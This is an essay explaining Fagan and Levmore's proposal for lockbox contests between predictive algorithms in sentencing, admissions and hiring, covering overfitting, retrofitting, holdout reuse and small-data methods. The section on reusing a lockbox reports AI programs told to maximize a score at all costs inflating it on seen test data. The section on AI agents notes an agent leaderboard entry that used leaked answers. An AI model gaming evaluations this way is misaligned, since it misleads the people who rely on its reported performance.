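# Fagan and Levmore's "Competing Algorithms for Law" on sentencing, admissions and employment

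## What problem does the article set out to solve?

"Competing Algorithms for Law: Sentencing, Admissions, and Employment," by the legal scholars Frank Fagan and Saul Levmore, was published in the University of Chicago Law Review in 2021 (volume 88, pages 367 to 412). It concerns how courts, universities and employers should choose among algorithms that predict people's behavior, such as whether a prisoner will commit a new crime after release. Fagan and Levmore argue that the institution should hold a contest. Competitors build their algorithms from part of the records of past cases. The institution keeps the rest in a "lockbox" and adopts the algorithm that best predicts the outcomes of those hidden cases. Fagan and Levmore think this is better than disclosing all the data and the algorithm itself, as many policymakers and legal scholars have demanded, because a person who can see everything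 can build a rival algorithm that happens to favor himself.

Levmore has a law degree and a doctorate in economics, and was dean of the University of Chicago Law School from 2001 to 2009, according to the school's *Saul Levmore* profile page. Fagan taught at EDHEC Business School in France from 2017 to 2022, then moved to South Texas College of Law Houston, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2024). The two had already written together about machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in past cases and uses them to predict new ones. Many lawyers expected it to replace broad legal standards ("drive with reasonable care") with detailed rules (a speed limit for every road and hour). In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Rules, Standards, and Judicial Discretion* (2019), however, Fagan and Levmore argued that machine learning works less well when the future differs from the past,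 and that in those cases a judge and a machine together do better than a machine alone.

In their 2021 article, Fagan and Levmore ask how a court can know whether an algorithm is good, and what should happen when the person it disadvantages presents a competing one. They assume that algorithmic prediction is useful, citing a 2018 study of bail decisions by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. In that study's simulations, using an algorithm cut crime by 24.7 percent with no change in the number of people jailed, or cut jailing by 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. Fagan and Levmore set aside most of the constitutional and ethical objections to using such algorithms.

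### State v. Loomis

Fagan and Levmore start with a criminal case, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors charged Loomis with five counts over a drive-by shooting and said he had driven the car. Loomis denied any part in the shooting and said he drove the car only afterward. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. Under the plea agreement, the court dismissed the other three charges, but the judge could still consider them at sentencing.

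Before the sentencing hearing, the state's Department of Corrections prepared a report on Loomis that included his scores from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial risk assessment tool. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview with him to rate the risks of pretrial, general and violent recidivism, each on a scale of one to ten. Loomis scored as high risk on all three. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could learn how COMPAS weighed the facts. The department warned in its report that the scores were not meant for deciding whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, but the prosecutor asked the judge to use them anyway. The judge ruled out probation, citing the risk scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, including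 his record under earlier supervision. The judge sentenced Loomis to six years of confinement and five of supervision after release.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the use of COMPAS had denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He said the secrecy of the method kept him from checking whether the information behind his sentence was accurate. He also objected that a score built on group data was no substitute for an individual judgment, and that COMPAS took his sex into account. David Thompson, an expert witness for the defense, told the trial judge that the court did not know whether COMPAS was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

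The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all of this in July 2016. The justices reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers about his record that came with the scores, and could bring other evidence to show the scores were wrong. They found that counting sex made the predictions more accurate. They also noted that the trial judge had said he would have given the same sentence without COMPAS. Under the ruling, a judge may consider a risk score as one factor among several, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must name other factors that independently support the sentence. The court also required written warnings with the scores. A comment on the case in the Harvard Law Review, also titled *State v. Loomis*, doubted that the warnings would do much, because they give no guidance on how far to discount a score.

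Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and had got few answers. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. Accounts of the data behind COMPAS also differ. Fagan and Levmore describe an algorithm that a firm built from data the state had given it, while the Supreme Court of Wisconsin describes a tool that compared defendants with a national sample and that nobody had yet validated on a Wisconsin population. (A footnote in the article, which traces the early development of COMPAS to 30,000 survey responses from several jurisdictions, is closer to the court's account.) If the court is right, publishing the formula would still have left open whether the scores were accurate for people sentenced in Wisconsin. To settle that, someone would have had to run the tool on Wisconsin cases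 with known outcomes and count its mistakes.

### Overfitting and withheld data

The article's central technical question is which cases to count mistakes on. An algorithm of this kind learns from training data, which are past cases with known outcomes. A flexible enough algorithm can match those cases almost perfectly by fitting even their chance features, which statisticians call overfitting. It then does very well on the training data but badly on new cases.

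Fagan and Levmore illustrate the problem with dice. Someone throws pairs of dice thousands of times, recording each result along with the dice's color and weight, the time of day, the room temperature and whether the thrower's fingers were crossed. An algorithm must predict whether a given throw is more likely than not to come up twelve. Fair dice come up twelve once in 36 throws, so the right answer is always no. But suppose five throws came up twelve when the dice were orange and weighed 7.2 grams, the time was 3:15 p.m., the room was 64 degrees and the thrower's fingers were crossed. The algorithm may learn to predict a twelve whenever those conditions recur, even though, with so many details recorded, some combination was bound to match several twelves by chance.

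The other example comes from the stock market. A statistician searching through enough data could find that Apple shares rise on the day after the New York Yankees win by three runs. An enthusiast could then explain that a big victory cheers up investors in New York, who buy Apple. The story makes the pattern sound like a discovery, but the enthusiast made it up to fit a pattern the statistician had already found.

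The usual remedy for overfitting is to set aside some of the data before building the algorithm. An investor who wants to predict prices in 2016 and 2017 can build an algorithm on data from 2010 to 2013 and then score it on data from 2014 and 2015. An accidental pattern from the earlier years will probably not repeat in the later ones, so the score will fall. Withholding data helps the analyst catch overfitting but does not prevent it, and it can miss some cases. The Yankees win by three runs only a few times a season, so a false link between those wins and prices might pass the test by luck. Fagan and Levmore therefore also want people to judge which data the algorithm should use, and would leave baseball scores out.

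An analyst also has to leave the withheld cases unused until the algorithm is finished. If he tries many versions on them and keeps the one that scores best, he has in effect trained on them, and that version's score is again partly luck.

### The "clever argument"

Suppose Wisconsin gave a firm one part of its data, tested the firm's algorithm on the other part, and found that it predicts better than judges do. The algorithm rates a defendant as a high risk, and he faces six years in prison. Fagan and Levmore imagine him responding with what they call the "clever argument." He asks for all the data behind the prediction, including the part used for testing, so that he can build his own algorithm. If his algorithm predicts better than the state's and suggests a shorter sentence, he argues, the court should use his to sentence him.

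The argument is attractive, and Fagan and Levmore admit that it persuaded them at first and expect it to persuade judges too. The defendant faces a secret formula and asks only for a chance to answer the other side's evidence, which a party in court normally gets. He offers to submit to a test of accuracy, which is also how the state defends its own algorithm. If his predictor wins that test, it is hard to say why the court should keep using the worse one.

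The test would be unequal because the state's firm never saw the withheld cases before its algorithm had to predict them, whereas the defendant wants to study them first. A good score for his algorithm on those cases would therefore show very little. He also knows who he is, which the firm did not have in mind when it built its algorithm. He can search his own characteristics (his height, his work history, the number of symbols in his street address) for any he shares with people who stayed out of trouble. If he tries enough of them, some will fit by chance. He then copies the state's algorithm as best he can and adds one of these traits. The new version predicts the old cases at least as well as the original, because he chose the trait to fit them, and it now rates him as low risk.

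A defendant could try many versions of an algorithm, show the court the one that favors him, and keep quiet about the rest. Fagan and Levmore call this retrofitting, which means adding variables after looking at the data to get the result one wants. Like overfitting, it exploits accidental patterns in the data, but here someone with an interest in the outcome chooses among them. Courts would not accept this from the state. If Wisconsin had hired three firms and used only the harshest of their predictions, Fagan and Levmore write, Loomis would have had an excellent claim. A defendant with money can already shop for a friendly psychiatrist or lie detector examiner, and if he had all the data he could shop for an algorithm too.

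Data scientists would probably tell the court to forbid retrofitting and keep the withheld cases from defendants. Fagan and Levmore think this is unrealistic in an American courtroom, where each side builds arguments to defeat the other's and judges are unlikely to tell a defendant facing prison that only the state may bring an algorithm. Fagan and Levmore therefore look for a way to let the defendant offer a competing algorithm and have it tested on cases he has not been able to study.

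### An illustration with invented numbers

These numbers are not from the article, but they show how easily the search succeeds. Suppose that 30 percent of released prisoners reoffend, which is not far from the real figure in Wisconsin. Jones and Streveler (2012) reported in *Recidivism After Release From Prison* that the share who committed a new offense and returned to the state's Department of Corrections within three years had fallen to 32.4 percent, from a high of 45.3 percent in 1993. Suppose also that the defendant lists 100 of his traits that have nothing to do with crime, and that five people in each data set share any given trait.

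A trait looks perfectly protective if none of the five people with it reoffended. Each had a 70 percent chance of not reoffending, so the probability that none did is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. The probability that the trait looks perfect by luck in two separate data sets is 0.17 × 0.17, or about 3 percent.

| Data sets the defendant can search | Chance that a meaningless trait looks perfect in all of them | Expected number among 100 traits | Chance of finding at least one |
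|---|---|---|---|
| One | 17% | 17 | almost certain |
| Two | 2.8% | 3 | 94% |
| Three | 0.5% | 0.5 | 38% |

In the clever argument, the defendant is in the second row, so he sees both the training data and the withheld data. He will almost certainly find a trait that none of the reoffenders in either set had, and to a judge that trait will seem to have passed two tests. But if the state has kept back a third set that neither side has seen, there is only a 17 percent chance, the same as for any other meaningless trait, that none of the reoffenders in that set had it. The third set gives this protection only as long as he cannot search it too. If he could search all three sets with a list of 1,000 traits instead of 100, he could expect to find about five that no reoffender in any of the sets had.

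These figures assume that the traits are independent of one another and of reoffending, and that exactly five people have each trait in every set. Real traits overlap, since people with steady jobs are also more likely to have a fixed address. This overlap does not change the expected numbers, but it makes the lucky traits cluster, which usually lowers the chance of finding at least one. The assumption that five people in every set have the trait matters more. If nobody in the third set has it, testing on that set cannot expose it. If five people have it in a set of several thousand, a wrong prediction about one or two of them will hardly change the overall score of an algorithm that otherwise copies the state's. Fagan and Levmore expect a well-advised defendant to look for such a rare trait, so the rules of a contest have to deal with unusual traits as well as hidden data.

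## How would a contest between algorithms work in sentencing?

The state first decides what to predict. Fagan and Levmore's working example is whether a released prisoner commits a felony within five years. The state then gives contestants some of its records of past prisoners, including outcomes, and keeps the rest in a "lockbox". It scores the finished algorithms on the lockbox cases. Judges use the algorithm with the best score when they sentence new defendants, provided it also predicts better than judges do on their own. As sponsor, the state writes the rules and can forbid contestants to use certain variables.

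Fagan and Levmore consider four versions of this plan. The versions differ mainly in who may compete and in what a defendant can do if the winning algorithm's result is unfavorable to him.

### A contest among firms

In the most modest version, Wisconsin hires three firms instead of one and gives them the same records. It tests their algorithms on cases it withheld from them and keeps the best, taking price into account. The state can then tell a court that it looked for accuracy and did not shop for a harsh prediction. The defendant also finds it harder to improve on the best of several algorithms than on a single firm's, unless he has studied the withheld cases. But the state has to pay several firms, and the defendant still has no part in the process, so he has as much reason as before to ask for all the data.

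### Dividing the data in three

Fagan and Levmore designed the next version for a court that grants the defendant's request. The state divides its records into three parts. The firm builds its algorithm on part one, and the state tests it on part two. The defendant then receives both parts and builds a rival. The state scores the two algorithms on part three, which neither the firm nor the defendant has seen. A trait that the defendant chose because it happened to fit the first two parts may even hurt him, since several reoffenders in part three may share it.

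Fagan and Levmore concede that the defendant keeps an advantage, because he has learned from two parts of the data and the firm from only one. The state could remove this advantage by letting the firm rebuild its algorithm on both parts before the final test. A harder problem is that every part is now smaller, and the next defendant will want to see the third part. If the state sets aside another part for each new defendant, the parts will soon be too small to test an algorithm.

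Even a third set can miss very rare traits, so Fagan and Levmore would let the state exclude any variable that does not measurably improve prediction. A programmer can check this by removing the variable and seeing whether accuracy falls. In their example, an algorithm is right 50.71 percent of the time with or without the number of letters in a person's home address, so the state could exclude that variable.

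### An open contest with a prize

Fagan and Levmore prefer a contest modeled on Kaggle, a website where organizations post data and anyone may compete to predict the withheld answers. A state would publish the first part of its data and offer the public a prize, using money it now spends on experts. When Fagan and Levmore's article came out, Kaggle had completed 429 contests and was running 22 more, nine of which offered money. Yao (2026) reports in *Stranded Credentials* that Kaggle's archive held 18.7 million entries by July 2026.

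The defendant may also enter the contest. He can build traits that favor him into his algorithm, but they are unlikely to help him win unless they predict behavior. He can also advertise his characteristics in the hope that another contestant, perhaps a law school clinic, will test them, or offer his own prize for the algorithm that does best on the state's withheld data. Fagan and Levmore doubt that the defendant's prize would change the result much. They think the contest would mainly benefit poor defendants, who could use strangers' work at no cost.

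Fagan and Levmore don't specify what contestants would hand in, but Kaggle has used two formats. In the older one, contestants received the facts of each hidden case without the outcome, and uploaded their predictions. In the newer one, they hand in a program, and Kaggle runs it on data they never see. According to Yao, Kaggle held 26 medal contests in the older format and none in the newer in 2016. In 2024, it held three in the older format and 24 in the newer. The newer format suits sentencing better, because contestants who had the hidden prisoners' ages, towns and criminal records could look up some of the outcomes.

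### Theories and the judge's override

A rule against variables with no measurable predictive power can be unfair to an unusual defendant. Fagan and Levmore imagine a man of 63.2 years who badly injured his knee in prison. The records contain nobody like him, so he cannot show from the data that his age and injury matter. A judge can see at once that he is unlikely to commit another violent crime. Fagan and Levmore would let the judge overrule the winning algorithm here, and presumably also when doing so favors the state.

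A judge could also let a defendant add a variable to the winning algorithm if the defendant offers a plausible theory of why it matters. The number of symbols in his street address would fail this test, while church attendance or caring for his children might pass. Fagan and Levmore would allow even a theory that the defendant thought of after searching all the data. This is generous, because a defendant who finds several traits that favor him by chance needs a plausible theory for only one of them. The enthusiast who linked Yankees wins to Apple shares also had a theory. Judges would therefore reject implausible variables more reliably than plausible ones that predict nothing.

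The defendant can also ask the state to search its data again with bad knees included as a variable, since other prisoners must have had them too. The state may require the variable to be significant across all the records. It may also add other characteristics of his that count against him, much as a teacher who regrades an exam may lower the mark.

Fagan and Levmore prefer the open contest but doubt that courts will accept it soon. They expect courts to accept a simpler requirement first, that the state show it held some contest among algorithm makers. They also expect judges to keep the power to overrule the winning algorithm. *Loomis* supports this expectation, since it allows a risk score only as one factor among several.

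### Can a court turn the defendant's algorithm away?

Fagan and Levmore expect courts to let a defendant's algorithm compete with the state's. Yet in their list of reforms, they write that the law should not admit a defendant's algorithm that beats the state's purely on the state's own data. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because the first is a forecast and the second a recommendation, but if the forecast is right, courts will ignore the recommendation.

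Fagan and Levmore's solution is an open contest, which lets the defendant compete from the start on cases that no contestant has seen. A judge could then reject the "clever argument" and tell the defendant that he had his chance in the contest. This is a fair answer to someone who was awaiting sentence when the contest ran. But a man arrested a year later had no reason to enter, and the judge would be holding him to the result of a contest between other people. He would want a new contest, or at least a chance to challenge the winner.

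### Newspapers and the measure of success

Contestants can also learn some of what is in the lockbox from newspapers, which report on released prisoners who commit new crimes. A contestant who collects these reports can be almost certain that some of the people in them are in the lockbox, even if the state removes every name, and he can adjust his algorithm to flag people like them. A defendant would leave out of his algorithm any characteristic that he shares with them. Fagan and Levmore raise this problem and expect professional ethics to restrain the state's firm. They also suggest that the state withhold more of the data, but it is hard to see how this would help. If the state divides its records at random, and newspapers have named one in twenty of the reoffenders in those records, then newspapers have named about one in twenty of the reoffenders in the lockbox, whatever its size.

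Fagan and Levmore set aside the question of how to measure success and proceed on the "hope, or intuition" that Wisconsin can measure it. Investors can compare risk-adjusted profits, but success in sentencing is harder to measure. A simple count of new felonies gives a burglary the same weight as a murder, and a crime committed soon after release is hard to weigh against one committed three years later. An algorithm that reduces violent crime may do less to reduce crime overall. Fagan and Levmore note that sentencing guidelines already rank crimes by seriousness, so a state could borrow those weights. It would have to choose them before the contest, because different weights can produce a different winner.

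### Later defendants

If a defendant's algorithm wins, Fagan and Levmore think the state should use it until another algorithm beats it. The next defendant will argue that it is out of date. Since the contest, the state may have put ankle bracelets on released prisoners or installed cameras, and either could change who reoffends. The state will reply that little has changed, because it wants to keep its lockbox of withheld cases. Fagan and Levmore see no reason to use the same cases forever, but they do not think every defendant can demand a new set. They would require the state to replace the lockbox once it has many new cases, though they do not say how many. Until then, a judge who believes circumstances have changed can overrule the prediction.

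Several defendants may want to use the lockbox before the state replaces it. Fagan and Levmore suggest swearing each defendant's lawyer to secrecy about the test, and perhaps barring the lawyer and the hired expert from later similar cases. They admit this might require a statute.

Future data would be safer for the test, since nobody can study crimes that have not happened yet or read about them in the news. But a court can hardly wait years to sentence a defendant, so Fagan and Levmore suggest that judges sentence at the high end of the guideline range and later reduce the sentence if an algorithm based on the new data supports it. The burden of the delay falls on the prisoner. If the state counts felonies within five years of release, the test takes at least five years, and a man with Loomis's six years of confinement would have served most of them before the result was known. Counting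 over one or two years would be quicker, but Fagan and Levmore think it would yield too few cases. They do not claim to know which arrangement is best, and would begin by dividing the data in three.

### How often can the state use one lockbox?

Statisticians and computer scientists have the same problem whenever they reuse a test, because later contestants can learn a little about the hidden cases from each published result. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) advises people who run repeated contests to keep several test sets and retire one after each round. A state may not have enough data to do this.

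Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a way to use one set of hidden data for more tests. Analysts consult the data only through a program. An analyst submits a claim, such as his algorithm's accuracy on the training data. If the claim roughly matches the hidden data, the program confirms it and reveals nothing else. Otherwise, the program returns a figure with random noise added. Dwork and colleagues proved that the number of questions the program can safely answer grows exponentially with the number of hidden cases, as long as the analyst does not submit too many overfitted claims.

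They also give a simpler argument, which fits the courtroom well. Suppose each challenger learns only whether he won. After *k* challenges there are at most 2ᵏ possible records of wins and losses, so there are at most 2ᵏ algorithms the next challenger might submit in response. If each algorithm has a probability β of scoring misleadingly well on the lockbox, the one he submits has a probability of at most 2ᵏ × β of doing so. Since β falls exponentially as the lockbox grows, a large lockbox can support many such challenges.

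In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), Bertran, Roth and Wu worked out margins of error for this kind of test. With 5,000 hidden cases, 50 entries and at most seven changes of leader, the first leader's measured accuracy is within about 2.4 percentage points of its true accuracy, and the seventh's is within about 4.7. With a quarter as many cases, both margins would double. These are worst-case figures, and a sharper formula can cut them by up to half. Even so, a defendant who copies the leading algorithm and adds one rare trait will usually change its accuracy by far less than the margin of error, so a narrow win would be weak evidence that the new version is more accurate.

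A state could therefore require challengers to win by a clear margin. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed such a rule, the Ladder, in 2015 (described in Allouah and Duchi, *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, 2026). It changes the published best score only after a sufficiently large improvement. The state would still need a rule of this kind if lawyers were sworn to secrecy, because a court would normally announce whether the challenger won. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) presents a method that accounts for this leak by dividing a fixed allowance for error among all possible histories of wins and losses. None of these methods helps with aging data, since they measure accuracy only for people like those in the lockbox.

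In practice, reusing test data has done less damage than it could in theory. Allouah and Duchi cite a 2019 analysis of more than a hundred Kaggle contests that found little sign of severe overfitting. Bertran and colleagues had AI programs develop models on eight data sets, and those told only whether each attempt was an improvement did as well as those that saw full scores. But when the researchers gave the programs access to the test data and told them to maximize the score at all costs, the score at 38 of 102 checkpoints was more than 10 percent better than on fresh data. A defendant facing prison has the same incentive to maximize the score, which is a good reason to keep the lockbox data away from him.

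Allouah and Duchi show that reusing hidden data becomes riskier when a contest ranks entries on several criteria, because an entry then has many ways to be the best. With a fixed number of criteria, the hidden data need to grow only with the logarithm of the number of entries. If the number of criteria also grows, even as slowly as that logarithm, the data must grow with the square root of the number of entries. In simulated attacks on four tests of language models, an attacker who saw results for each task finished first on the reused data, but not on fresh data, in 95 percent of trials on average. When he saw the overall score only if it set a new record, the figure was 49 percent. Those attacks took thousands of entries, far more than a court would consider. But a state that published separate scores for violent crime, property crime and missed court dates could safely test fewer entries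 on the same hidden data than one that published a single score.

### AI agents as contestants

Fagan and Levmore hoped that enthusiasts and law school clinics would build algorithms for defendants who could not pay for them. AI agents, which write and run their own code to reach a goal, can now do much of this work. OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (2024) tests agents on 75 past Kaggle contests, and in October 2024 the best agent earned a medal in about 17 percent of them. By February 2026 the top entry on the leaderboard had reached 78 percent, with 24 hours for each contest, but its developers noted that it had used leaked answers. The best entries without such a note reached 61 percent, one of them in 12 hours.

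Any contest sponsor can accidentally release data that reveals the outcome the algorithms are supposed to predict. In a contest about requests for free pizza, the data included the username of the person who gave the pizza, if known, which showed which requests had succeeded. A state would have to search its prison records for similar leaks, such as a field that officials fill in only after a new arrest.

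Other results also suggest that entering a contest now takes few resources. The agent in *EurekAgent* (2026) reached medal level in six of seven past contests, with one graphics processor and a 24-hour limit for each. In *AgentGA* (2026), an agent beat 71 percent of human entrants on average across 16 contests, and AutoGluon, a free program that builds standard models automatically, beat 58 percent. Results on past contests may overstate agents' ability because the winning solutions are often public. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) notes that developers who let agents search the web do not report blocking material about the contest.

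*AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an October 2025 contest in which 29 teams worked with artificial data on 17 tasks, such as predicting which patients would return to the hospital. The researchers later gave three AI agents ten minutes per task, without human help, and the agents' scores would have placed them 9th, 10th and 11th. The best teams combined people and AI, with people deciding what to try and AI writing the code. One team gave up on fully independent agents partly because of the fees for running them. The ranking may understate what agents can do, because the researchers designed the tasks so that standard methods would do badly, ten minutes is very little time, and AI models have improved since. An agent that placed ninth among 29 teams would already be a useful start for a public defender's office with no data scientist.

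The same agents make retrofitting easier. A defendant who obtained the withheld data could have an agent test thousands of his traits overnight, and even without the data he could submit a huge number of entries. Luo and colleagues allowed each team 100 entries per task over ten days. A state would need a much lower limit for a lockbox that has to last several years.

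## Does the method work where data are few or missing, as in admissions and hiring?

Fagan and Levmore extend their proposal to universities with some confidence and to employers with much less. A state that runs a sentencing contest has thousands of past cases and an outcome that officials already record. A university has fewer cases and vaguer goals, and an employer may have only a handful of comparable people to learn from. Fagan and Levmore also discuss a gap in the data that affects all three equally: nobody sees how a rejected applicant would have done, or how a prisoner would have behaved if a judge had released him earlier.

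### University admissions

Fagan and Levmore imagine a university that wants students who will do well in its courses and go on to selective graduate programs. Its algorithm weights an applicant's high school grades by how earlier students from the same school performed. It also uses ACT and SAT scores, and perhaps results in spelling bees and math contests. The university keeps the algorithm secret, but an applicant can approximate it by observing whom the university admits and rejects. She then looks for a trait she shares with successful students there, such as membership in a high school debate team, and offers a rival algorithm that includes it.

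This is retrofitting, but it is harder to spot than a defendant's use of his street address, because anyone can think of a reason why debating helps in college. Applicants already do something similar when they tailor their essays and interviews to what a university seems to want.

In another example, an applicant notices that several students who worked at a car wash in high school did extremely well at the university. Fagan and Levmore argue that she should want the university to withhold some of its data from her, even though her discovery could help the university as well as herself. She can show that the pattern is more than a coincidence only if it also holds for students whose records she never saw. This reasoning will persuade an applicant who believes in her variable, but one who only wants to get in would still rather search all the data, so the university has to impose the rule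 itself.

A real university also wants athletes, future donors, student leaders, a diverse class and the occasional Nobel Prize winner. The more openly it states how it weighs these aims, the easier it is for applicants to retrofit. But retrofitting is harder to fault when the aims are complicated or unstated. If an applicant's algorithm would admit a different class, the university can hardly show that this class is worse if it has never said what makes a class good. A university that commits to a weighted list of goals can score any rival algorithm on withheld data.

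Fagan and Levmore therefore suggest that a university announce that it will fill, say, 60 percent of its class by academic promise, using the algorithm that wins a contest. People would choose the rest of the class and could experiment with other goals. Fagan and Levmore expect interest groups to fight over the 60 percent, and some universities to respond by keeping their own figure secret.

One of those goals, diversity, has since become much harder to pursue. In 2016, in a case that Fagan and Levmore cite, the US Supreme Court upheld a University of Texas admissions program that counted race in an index of applicants' achievements. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Court struck down the race-conscious admissions programs of Harvard and the University of North Carolina. According to the legal scholar Deborah Hellman's *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means*, the Court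 thought such programs rely on racial stereotypes and harm the applicants they do not prefer. The Court did not explicitly overrule *Grutter v. Bollinger*, the 2003 decision that had allowed a law school to consider race, and it left open whether military academies may do so. A university that sponsors a contest now cannot safely let contestants use an applicant's race as a variable. Hellman examines whether it may seek diversity through rules that do not mention race.

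### Hiring and reasoning from one case

Fagan and Levmore doubt that contests can improve most hiring. A board member may say that the two best chief executives he has known had law degrees, so the company should hire a lawyer. No algorithm can test this claim, because there are too few chief executives to study and too many possible reasons for their success. A university that wants to learn from its two most successful professors can't divide its data either. Both may have gone to Columbia, started at age 30 and vacationed in France last summer, but a committee that interviewed only people with those traits would look ridiculous.

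People can reason sensibly from very few cases. In Fagan and Levmore's example, someone has a bad meal at Restaurant A on Tuesday and a delicious one at Restaurant B on Wednesday, and must choose a place for a birthday dinner. Two meals are too few to prove anything statistically, but it is reasonable to choose B, and even to prefer an untried Restaurant C to A. Fagan and Levmore call this Bayesian reasoning: starting from a prior belief and adjusting it to the evidence. Suppose the diner begins by treating every possible share of good meals at each restaurant, from none to all, as equally likely. Bayes' theorem then gives a one-in-three chance of a good meal at A, one in two at C and two in three at B.

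The same arithmetic would also favor Wednesdays over Tuesdays. The owner of A might well blame the day, but the diner already believes that restaurants differ more than weekdays do. Her conclusion depends largely on that belief, which is useful because she held it before she ate. For hiring, Fagan and Levmore therefore want theories that people held before seeing the evidence. They are stricter here than in sentencing, where they would let a judge accept a plausible theory that the defendant thought of after searching the data.

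Fagan and Levmore allow one narrow use of contests in hiring. If an employer values something countable, such as patents or citations, it can learn from successful people across the country instead of only its own staff. There might then be enough records to divide into two or even three parts. Even then, they call data science "barely appropriate," though they add that hiring committees also rely on untested, homemade rules.

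Most of Fagan and Levmore's examples are senior or unusual jobs. A company that hires thousands of drivers or call center agents has far more cases, and a software firm that screens applications for many companies may have more still. For these firms, the amount of data is less of an obstacle than choosing which outcome to predict, because one employer may want people who stay for years and another may want high sales. All employers lack information about how the people they did not hire would have performed.

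### How many cases are enough?

Fagan and Levmore think even sentencing data are too scarce for convincing results. They report that 2,379 of the prisoners Wisconsin released in 2011 reoffended within three years, and only 840 of those counted as violent offenders. They compare such numbers with a 2016 textbook's rule of thumb that deep learning, which is machine learning with large neural networks, needs about 5,000 examples per category to perform acceptably and at least 10 million to match or exceed people. Fagan and Levmore cannot think of any legal application with 10 million cases.

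That rule is a poor guide to sentencing. People are very good at recognizing objects in photographs, so an algorithm has to be excellent to match them, but they are much worse at predicting crime. Prison records also form a table, with a row for each person and a column for each fact, and for a long time other methods worked better than neural networks on tables. Fagan and Levmore mention in their footnotes pretrial risk tools that Florida, Ohio and Virginia each built from fewer than 2,000 cases, and another tool built from 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions. The tools built from few cases may not be very accurate, but a state does not need millions of cases to build an algorithm worth testing.

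Methods for small tables have also improved since 2021. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, presented TabPFN, a neural network trained on artificial tables. The researchers generated about 100 million tables, each with its own invented pattern of causes and effects, hid some of the outcomes, and trained the network to fill them in. When a user gives it a real table, the network predicts the missing outcomes in one step, without further training.

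On tables with up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN took an average of 2.8 seconds to outperform a combination of older methods tuned for four hours. It did as well with half the training cases as the next best method did with all of them. Hollmann and colleagues describe its predictions as approximately Bayesian, with the artificial tables supplying the prior. TabPFN resembles the diner in this way, but its prior covers the patterns that tables tend to contain and includes nothing about why a bad knee would keep a man from committing burglary.

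The method's advantage varies with the data. *TabPFN-3* (2026), by the method's developer, Prior Labs, reports that the limit for top performance grew from 1,000 rows in the first version to a million in the latest. *Beyond IID* (2026), whose authors include Prior Labs staff, compared 11 models on 142 data sets. Models of the TabPFN type did best on the smallest tables, but older methods did better on very large ones and on "grouped" data, where the algorithm must make predictions for a hospital or country absent from its training data. A state that had to rely on other states' records would face the same problem.

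Medical results are less favorable to the new method. Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues (2026), in *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, tested TabPFN on 12 tasks, such as predicting whether a cancer patient would survive five years. The best older model beat it on ten, though most of the gaps were no more than 0.02 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The comparison somewhat favored the older methods, because TabPFN was compared with whichever of twelve did best on each task, and some of the tables were very large. A contest would settle such disputes case by case, because the sponsor does not have to know in advance which method suits its data.

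Better methods reduce the number of cases needed to build an algorithm but not the number needed to test it. The table below illustrates this with Fagan and Levmore's Wisconsin figures, assuming that the state puts a third of the 2011 cases in the lockbox and that an algorithm correctly flags half of the reoffenders there. The last column gives the 95 percent margin of error for the share of reoffenders flagged.

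| Reoffenders among 2011 releases | Total | In the lockbox | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,379 | 793 | ±3.5 |
| Violent | 840 | 280 | ±5.9 |
| Served one year or less | 884 | 295 | ±5.7 |
| Served more than five years | 111 | 37 | ±16 |

The state could test an algorithm's overall performance reasonably well, but it would learn little about how the algorithm performs for people with long sentences like Loomis's. Combining ten years of releases would cut each margin by about two-thirds, at the cost of including older cases. (When two algorithms face the same cases, the margin on the difference between them is often smaller, because they tend to make the same mistakes.)

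A country can also combine its records. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* describes forecasts built from a national database of convicted offenders. The researchers counted only new convictions, to avoid treating a wrongful arrest as a crime. They acknowledge that this misses crimes that police never detect or that do not end in conviction, so even a very large database can record the wrong outcome for some people.

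Universities run short of cases sooner. A law school may have enough students to learn how well test scores predict first-year grades, but very few physics majors from a particular college. Fagan and Levmore ask how many good students a Professor Eze must send before the school should trust his recommendations, but they don't answer the question. In a footnote, they suppose that six students in a hundred came with his recommendation and did better only in contracts. They conclude that the recommendation is probably irrelevant, even if a first analysis found it statistically significant.

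### Outcomes that nobody observes

Other gaps in the data remain no matter how many cases an institution collects. Fagan and Levmore imagine judges who find very tall defendants intimidating and keep them in prison until they are too old to commit serious crimes. The state's records will then contain almost no tall people who left prison young. Tall defendants may be safe, but an algorithm cannot learn this when judges have released so few of them young, and more records from the same judges will not help.

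Facial recognition is easier because someone can check whether the system named the right person, so every success or mistake adds to the data. The police can also add new photographs as people age. In sentencing, the state can check a prediction that someone is safe by releasing him, but it can't check a prediction that he is dangerous if it keeps him in prison because of it.

Fagan and Levmore call an algorithm "synthetic" if it fills gaps in the data with theory and assumptions. The usual assumption is that people with the same recorded characteristics behave alike. If a released man fled, for example, the algorithm counts a jailed man of the same age and criminal history as someone who would also have fled. The assumption fails if the judge jailed the second man because of something the records omit, such as a threat he made in court. Fagan and Levmore think almost every legal application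 needs such assumptions.

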